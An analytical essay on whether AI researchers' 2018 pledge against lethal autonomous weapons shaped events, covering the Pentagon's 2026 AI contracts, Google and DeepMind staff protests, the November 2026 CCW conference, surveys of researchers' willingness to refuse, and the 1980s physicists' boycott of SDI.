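In early 2026 the Pentagon held a $100 million prize contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) cited anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing. The companies and the Pentagon's innovation unit did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, whose report appeared in The News International (2026).

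In *Getting Swarmer*, Tangermann compared the news with Musk's signature on the 2018 pledge and concluded that he was now looking to develop what he had opposed. The software's first job is to turn spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones, which is fairly harmless by the pledge's standard. According to The Decoder, later phases of the contest include finding targets and eventually engaging them. If a commander names each target aloud, a person is still intervening, but if she tells the swarm to clear a valley and the drones select the people in it as targets, Musk's companies would be building the weapon he promised not to build. The reports do not show which of these the Pentagon wanted.

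So it is too early to say that Musk broke the pledge, but he came much closer to doing so than he had with SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Neither he nor any other well-known signatory seems to have publicly renounced it.

Google advanced in the same contest, then told the government on 11 February that it was pulling out. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records showing that an internal ethics review led to the decision. Google thus turned down work on a particular weapon even though it had never signed the pledge and had dropped its own promise a year earlier.

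Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons at the time.

### Anthropic's refusal and Google's contract

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its existing Pentagon contract. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon, under defence secretary Pete Hegseth, ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as Nolan (2026) described in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

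Anthropic was open to some military work, as its entry in the drone contest shows. APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, published in June by a network of digital rights groups, cited an NBC investigation that reported Claude had played a role in supporting American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Anthropic's position on weapons resembled the pledge's, since both allow work for military customers but oppose machines that kill on their own. Anthropic's restrictions, however, were in a contract, and the company lost business when it insisted on them.

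Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's restrictions, signed a deal for "all lawful use". Its employees protested, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Musk's xAI signed on similar terms, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

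On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, according to Space War's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Quartz (2026) quotes their worry about "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, which they said included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but were not limited to them. Their request went further than the pledge. Google cannot see how its models are used on a classified network, so they thought it could only be sure of avoiding harm by staying off such networks.

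Google confirmed the next day that it had signed the contract, which lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a sentence from the contract under which Gemini is not intended, and should not be used, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". If the Pentagon kept to that sentence, Google would stay fairly close to what DeepMind promised in 2018.

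Legal experts consulted by the press thought the sentence had no legal force, however, and the contract gives Google no right to veto what the government does, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard in the model that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI had kept somewhat more protection, though it had published only a small part of its contract.

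A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and that he was more concerned about the precedent for later systems. This is some reassurance that Gemini won't itself be an autonomous weapon in the near term, but it offers little reassurance if the model picks targets on a server and passes them to a weapon.

Protests continued inside the company. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, according to the same researcher. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union, which would represent around 1,000 staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists their demands:

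- that Google restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance
- that an independent body oversee ethics
- that each employee have the right to refuse work on moral grounds

They also wanted to end all use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, and planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Google replied that it valued "constructive dialogue" and pointed out that DeepMind's employees as a whole had not voted on a union.

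The right to refuse is especially relevant to the pledge. A DeepMind engineer who signed in 2018 promised not to support autonomous weapons, but her employer had not agreed to give her other work if she refused such work.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's AI contract with the Pentagon, and called it "shameful". He resigned over it, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The contract does mention autonomous weapons, despite the word "unrestricted" in that title, but Turner complained that the language was aspirational and nobody could enforce it.

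### Governments and the November 2026 conference

When the pledge appeared, 26 countries had endorsed a ban, according to Conn's press release; the 30 in the note under the pledge is a later figure. By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November 2026, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots (formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots), put the number in favour of binding rules at 98. The 2018 and 2026 counts measure slightly different things, because a binding instrument could regulate some of these weapons and permit others. Even so, support had clearly grown, and 98 is about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, if all those states belong to it.

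Delegates met in November amid alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, said armies were deploying such technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Tegmark said "slaughterbots", his term for these weapons, were killing innocent civilians.

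Neither of them described a particular attack, and the terms are broad. An AI system that proposes targets for an officer to approve, as in the campaign against Iran, is not a lethal autonomous weapon if the officer really decides. The signatories of the joint statement in June thought that officers often do not, and called the practice "rubber-stamping killing at speed and at scale". This is the same problem as the gun turret with an inattentive operator, but in a real war. The US government also planned to spend far more on autonomy, and requested $54.6 billion for the Defence Autonomous Warfare Group in its 2027 budget.

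Diplomats seemed to make progress in September 2026, when the CCW's member states ended a week in Geneva by agreeing on a framework for regulating or banning autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was not binding. Later that month, at a New York forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a treaty at the November conference.

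That conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions required consensus, and the states agreed only to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, as the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, put it (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

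Russia had refused the word "negotiate", and Thoni said that the states had settled on "elaborate" instead. The wording matters because diplomats who negotiate an instrument are normally expected to produce a text that states can join, whereas they could spend two years elaborating one and produce guidelines. Thoni expected the talks to sort out which weapons international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids and which it allows states to regulate. Scharre had been unable to draw a similar distinction in 2018.

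One diplomat who attended said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a binding protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility", according to an AFP report carried by Geo News. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing" and said the technology was "racing ahead".

Tegmark was harsher still, calling the outcome "an empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), eight years after he announced the pledge in Stockholm. He complained that states would go on talking "for the 14th year" and urged the frustrated states to take the matter to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. They could probably get a treaty much sooner that way, but it would bind only the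 countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

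## Do collective refusals create norms or only express disapproval?

Until states agree on a treaty, restraint in building autonomous weapons depends on national policy and any existing norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives a widely used account of how norms spread. A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who consider an accepted practice wrong and work through an organisation to persuade governments. Once enough governments agree, others follow in a "cascade", largely because they care about their reputation. In the last stage, laws and professional training help people internalise the norm, and they follow it without much thought.

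Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and about twice as many signed a treaty that December. But some states matter more than others because the norm would achieve little without them. Support from Britain and France, for example, mattered more because both had produced landmines.

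By count, support for a norm against autonomous weapons has passed this point, since 98 states is about half of the UN's members. But the cascade has not reached the United States, Russia or Israel. It is also unclear how much the refusals contributed. Walsh and Tegmark fit the description of norm entrepreneurs, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been lobbying governments since 2013, and support might have grown without any boycott or pledge.

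Finnemore and Sikkink also noted that people who break a norm usually feel they must justify themselves. The wording on human oversight in Google's Pentagon contract suggests that the company expected criticism without it. Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest is evidence against a norm of refusing such work, because the company cited a lack of resources rather than its ethics review. If refusal were expected, Google would have had little reason to give a different explanation. Perhaps the norm has some influence among AI researchers but very little at the Pentagon.

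Kerstin Vignard, a UN disarmament researcher, placed the AI community's appeals in an older tradition in her 2018 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Manifestos and open letters: Back to the future?* The best-known precedent is the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto against nuclear war. The manifesto was not binding, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control for decades. If the AI appeals follow this model, what the signatories do afterwards matters more than their signatures.

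### Belfield's case for the researchers

Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had real power over military work. Writing soon after Google had given up Project Maven, he analysed the researchers as experts, employees and people who could block a change of policy.

AI researchers form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of specialists with recognised knowledge, shared beliefs and a common political aim. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Such groups are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when officials listen to them, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers had put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda", but conceded that they had not won a ban or stopped military research. He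 expected their influence to shrink as the terms of the debate became more fixed. The 2026 conference supports his prediction, since the governments that blocked binding rules had ample expert advice.

As employees, researchers have bargaining power if their employer would lose more from a dispute than they would. Demis Hassabis, who signed the pledge, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that made it risky to protest in public.

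Belfield's third argument is that military AI work at the leading laboratories needs the agreement of the government, the managers and the employees, so it does not go ahead if a large group of employees refuses. He saw this as a reason few prominent American AI organisations were then developing autonomous weapons.

All this depended on two conditions. Researchers had to remain cohesive, and their skills had to remain scarce.

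Cohesion looks weaker in 2026. Almost 4,000 Google employees had opposed Maven, while about a thousand signed the 2026 letter against classified work, although the company had grown a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the letter asked for much more and may have put off people who object only to weapons. But the pledge's signatories also diverged. Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google sold Gemini, which DeepMind had helped build, to the Pentagon.

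It is harder to judge whether specialists are still scarce. Belfield expected more graduates but also more demand, and did not know which would grow faster. Google dropped Maven after the 2018 petition, but in 2026 it confirmed its contract a day after the letter. Its employees do seem to have lost leverage, though a larger supply of specialists need not be the reason. The Pentagon was now buying general models that companies had already built for other customers, so it might not have needed the weapons work an engineer refused to do. It had also shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, that it could penalize a company for refusing.

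The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic had no veto in Belfield's sense, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, xAI or Google. But Belfield correctly predicted that companies selling to the public would be more sensitive to protest than companies that depend on a few large clients, such as Palantir. OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its deal after customers boycotted ChatGPT, while Palantir had taken over Maven when Google left.

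### Can employers replace the people who refuse?

A given rate of refusal is more likely to stop a weapons project when few people are qualified to work on it. Suppose a project needs 20 specialists and 90% of qualified people refuse. If 1,000 people are qualified, 100 remain, five times as many as the project needs, and more than 98% would have to refuse to stop it. If only 50 are qualified, 5 remain and the project cannot go ahead as planned.

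Most weapons work probably draws on a large pool of specialists. Belfield cites estimates of 22,400 to 300,000 AI specialists, and if 90% of even the smallest number refused, 2,240 would remain. But the pool for a particular project can be much smaller if it needs people who know an unusual sensor, hold the right citizenship and can get a security clearance. Refusal that doesn't stop a project may still do some good by raising its costs, delaying it or leaving it with less capable staff. However, if better software let 5 specialists do the work of 20, a small pool would be large enough too.

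The same reasoning applies to companies. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, several other suppliers accepted them. If every company with a suitable model had refused, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to work around the refusal, but each company could win business by accepting the terms.

Some people conclude that refusal does more harm than good, because it leaves weapons to less careful builders. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a related argument when the company bid for a Pentagon cloud contract in 2018. One of his reasons for working with the Pentagon was that Microsoft could then take part in the debate about responsible use, according to *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020).

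This is a serious argument if the main danger is that weapons will make mistakes, since a conscientious engineer might build one less likely to mistake a farmer for a soldier. But the argument does not answer the pledge's moral objection, which applies to accurate weapons too. It also assumes that careful builders will have a say in how the military uses their work. Google has no veto under its contract, and Anthropic lost business by insisting on its restrictions. A supplier with no contractual rights can influence its customer mainly by threatening to leave, and that threat is credible only if the supplier is sometimes prepared to refuse.

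### How many would refuse?

The 90% in the example is higher than surveys support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team wrote to 3,030 of them in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. They were asked whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military. The team defined these weapons as systems that can choose targets and fire by themselves once a person has switched them on.

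Of the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. So most of these researchers were not against military work in general, and they objected to roughly the same kind of work that the pledge rules out.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to research such weapons. Three-quarters would avoid the project, and 42% would resign or threaten to resign. This second group was 31% of all respondents, which implies that about three-quarters of respondents opposed the work and roughly 55% would avoid it. If 55% of the hypothetical pool of 50 specialists refused, 22 or 23 would remain, and the project could go ahead after all.

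These are also only predictions about a hypothetical case, and people often find it easier to imagine resigning than to do it. A few people resigned from Google in 2018 and from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2026, far fewer than a third of the staff. Those resignations are not a fair test of the prediction, since none of these companies had announced that it would research autonomous weapons.

Aiken, Kagan and Page, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, surveyed people closer to the companies' everyday work. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals in the United States between March and May 2020, and 160, or 4%, responded. About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

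In an experiment, Aiken and colleagues described different contracts to different respondents. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with only eight of the 19 people (42%) who answered the question about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. Besides the small sample, a headset is not an autonomous weapon, and these figures are compatible with the strong opposition that Zhang and colleagues found.

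Belfield thought the Pentagon's proposed ethical principles might reconcile Silicon Valley to military work. The Pentagon adopted a set of principles in February 2020, and CSET's survey asked 72 people whether this changed their willingness to work on Pentagon projects. More than half reported no change, and nearly all the rest said they were more willing. The effect was modest, but it suggests that promises of restraint can help a military recruit people who might otherwise refuse.

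A later survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the US military, found no "unbridgeable" divide between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley (Edwards, 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use of AI*). Attitudes among Silicon Valley employees, defence contractors' staff and university alumni were fairly similar. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared its own survey with RAND's and found that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Defense Department projects, though their answers varied with the intended use. These surveys predate the Pentagon's disputes and contracts of 2026, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

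### The physicists' pledge against Star Wars

American physicists had tried a similar pledge in the 1980s. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, and his government began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. In June 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a petition at Cornell University. It argued that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", according to the magazine Physics Today. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two.

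Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. This is much clearer than the 2018 pledge, whose wording leaves many cases open, because a physicist knows whether she has applied to the SDI office for money. According to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a 1985 news report, Elliott Lieb of Princeton thought the promise would probably hurt those who refused the money, and his colleague Peter Meyers said the military was "where the money is these days".

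By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the SDI boycott pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments by the organisers' count, Physics Today reported in *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By October, the signatories included nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 leading physics departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. No one has shown that a comparable share of any leading AI department or laboratory signed the 2018 pledge.

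Even so, SDI did not run out of researchers. By August 1985, early in the campaign, academic scientists had sent its office close to 2,000 project applications. Dwight Duston, an official there, told The Christian Science Monitor in *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* that the office did not "get excited by two or three universities" that disliked its work. The pledge soon spread to far more universities, but Simon Worden, another SDI official, had a better reply in 1986. He pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, and thought that only a small percentage of technical and engineering people had signed.

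Worden argued that the wrong people were refusing, and some evidence supports him. At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, but the petition had gained less support among engineers. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts, according to Physics Today. The most likely applicants worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which were much more useful for missile defence than most of physics.

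Scientists at government and industrial laboratories, many of them already working on SDI, wrote a separate letter that asked Congress to limit the programme but did not promise to refuse its money. They had little control over who funded them, so for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign. The 2018 pledge has the same problem, because the people whose refusal would matter most have the strongest reason not to sign. A professor of medical imaging loses nothing by signing, but an engineer at an arms company may have to give up her job.

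The physicists also wanted to deny SDI their universities' prestige. Their pledge warned that researchers who took part in SDI would "give legitimacy to this program" while it was seeking support in Congress. Kogut hoped to slow the programme's growth long enough for Congress to reconsider it. For this to work, politicians only had to notice how many experts thought the programme was a mistake, even if it had enough staff.

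Congress cut the government's 1987 request for the Strategic Defense Initiative from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and also cut the 1988 request, according to Scribner in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. He mentioned the programme's declining technical credibility and anger over the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 missile treaty. Physics Today's *SDI* attributed the programme's loss of momentum to what was affordable and possible. In June 1986, more than 1,600 laboratory scientists had asked the Senate to slow the programme's growth, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *'Star wars' under the gun*.

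The pledge probably helped to publicise the technical doubts, but nobody can isolate its effect, and Congress might have made the same cuts without it. Those cuts were to the requested budget, so the programme's actual budget may still have risen.

The signatories also went further than many of their colleagues. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. So most of the profession accepted physicists taking SDI money for laboratory work. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do this work. Ruina was more worried. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he shared the concerns about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution"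 in putting pressure on colleagues. But without such pressure, a pledge remains a collection of personal decisions rather than a norm.

The physicists could also object to SDI on technical grounds, an advantage that AI researchers lack. Sheldon Glashow of Harvard thought the idea of a foolproof missile shield offended his colleagues' scientific judgment more than their morals. Two-thirds of those polled considered it improbable that SDI could protect the country's population. AI researchers can point out that autonomous weapons make mistakes, but they can't say that the weapons will never work, and part of their concern is that the weapons will work well. A government has less reason to defer to researchers on the moral question than on a technical one.

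### Why the boycott had more leverage than the pledge

KAIST responded to the boycott within hours, but no government or company is known to have changed a weapons project because of the pledge. The boycott targeted one university, whose president could end it on his own, whereas the pledge's signatories called on governments in general, and no particular official had to reply.

The boycott also threatened KAIST with the loss of contacts it could not easily replace. A weapons project can usually hire someone else with the same skills, but a university that has lost contact with Bengio and Hinton cannot make up for it by inviting two less famous researchers. Because KAIST needed the goodwill of these particular people, 57 signatories had more leverage over one university than thousands had over the arms industry. Arkin had reason to complain, though, that the threat also fell on people with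 no part in the contract.

KAIST could meet the boycott's demand with a statement, which made agreement easy but also makes the boycott weak evidence that anyone's conduct changed. If KAIST had never planned to build autonomous weapons, as Shin maintained, his assurance required no change. He could also have given the same assurance while continuing with such plans, since nobody would inspect the centre.

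Better evidence of a norm would be a project that KAIST cancelled or redesigned because of its promise, and none has come to light. The signatories could have demanded a concrete step, such as an end to the object-tracking work or an outside review of the contract. KAIST's compliance would then have been much stronger evidence, but the university would also have been more likely to refuse, and the boycott might have lasted longer and harmed its students.

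Shin's assurance may still have made a later violation more embarrassing, because critics could quote it. That would give it some of the force of a norm, but only if someone checks whether KAIST keeps it. When KAIST and LIG Nex1 agreed in 2025 to open a centre for autonomous defence systems, the boycotters do not appear to have organised a new boycott or publicly asked whether the 2018 assurance covered its work.
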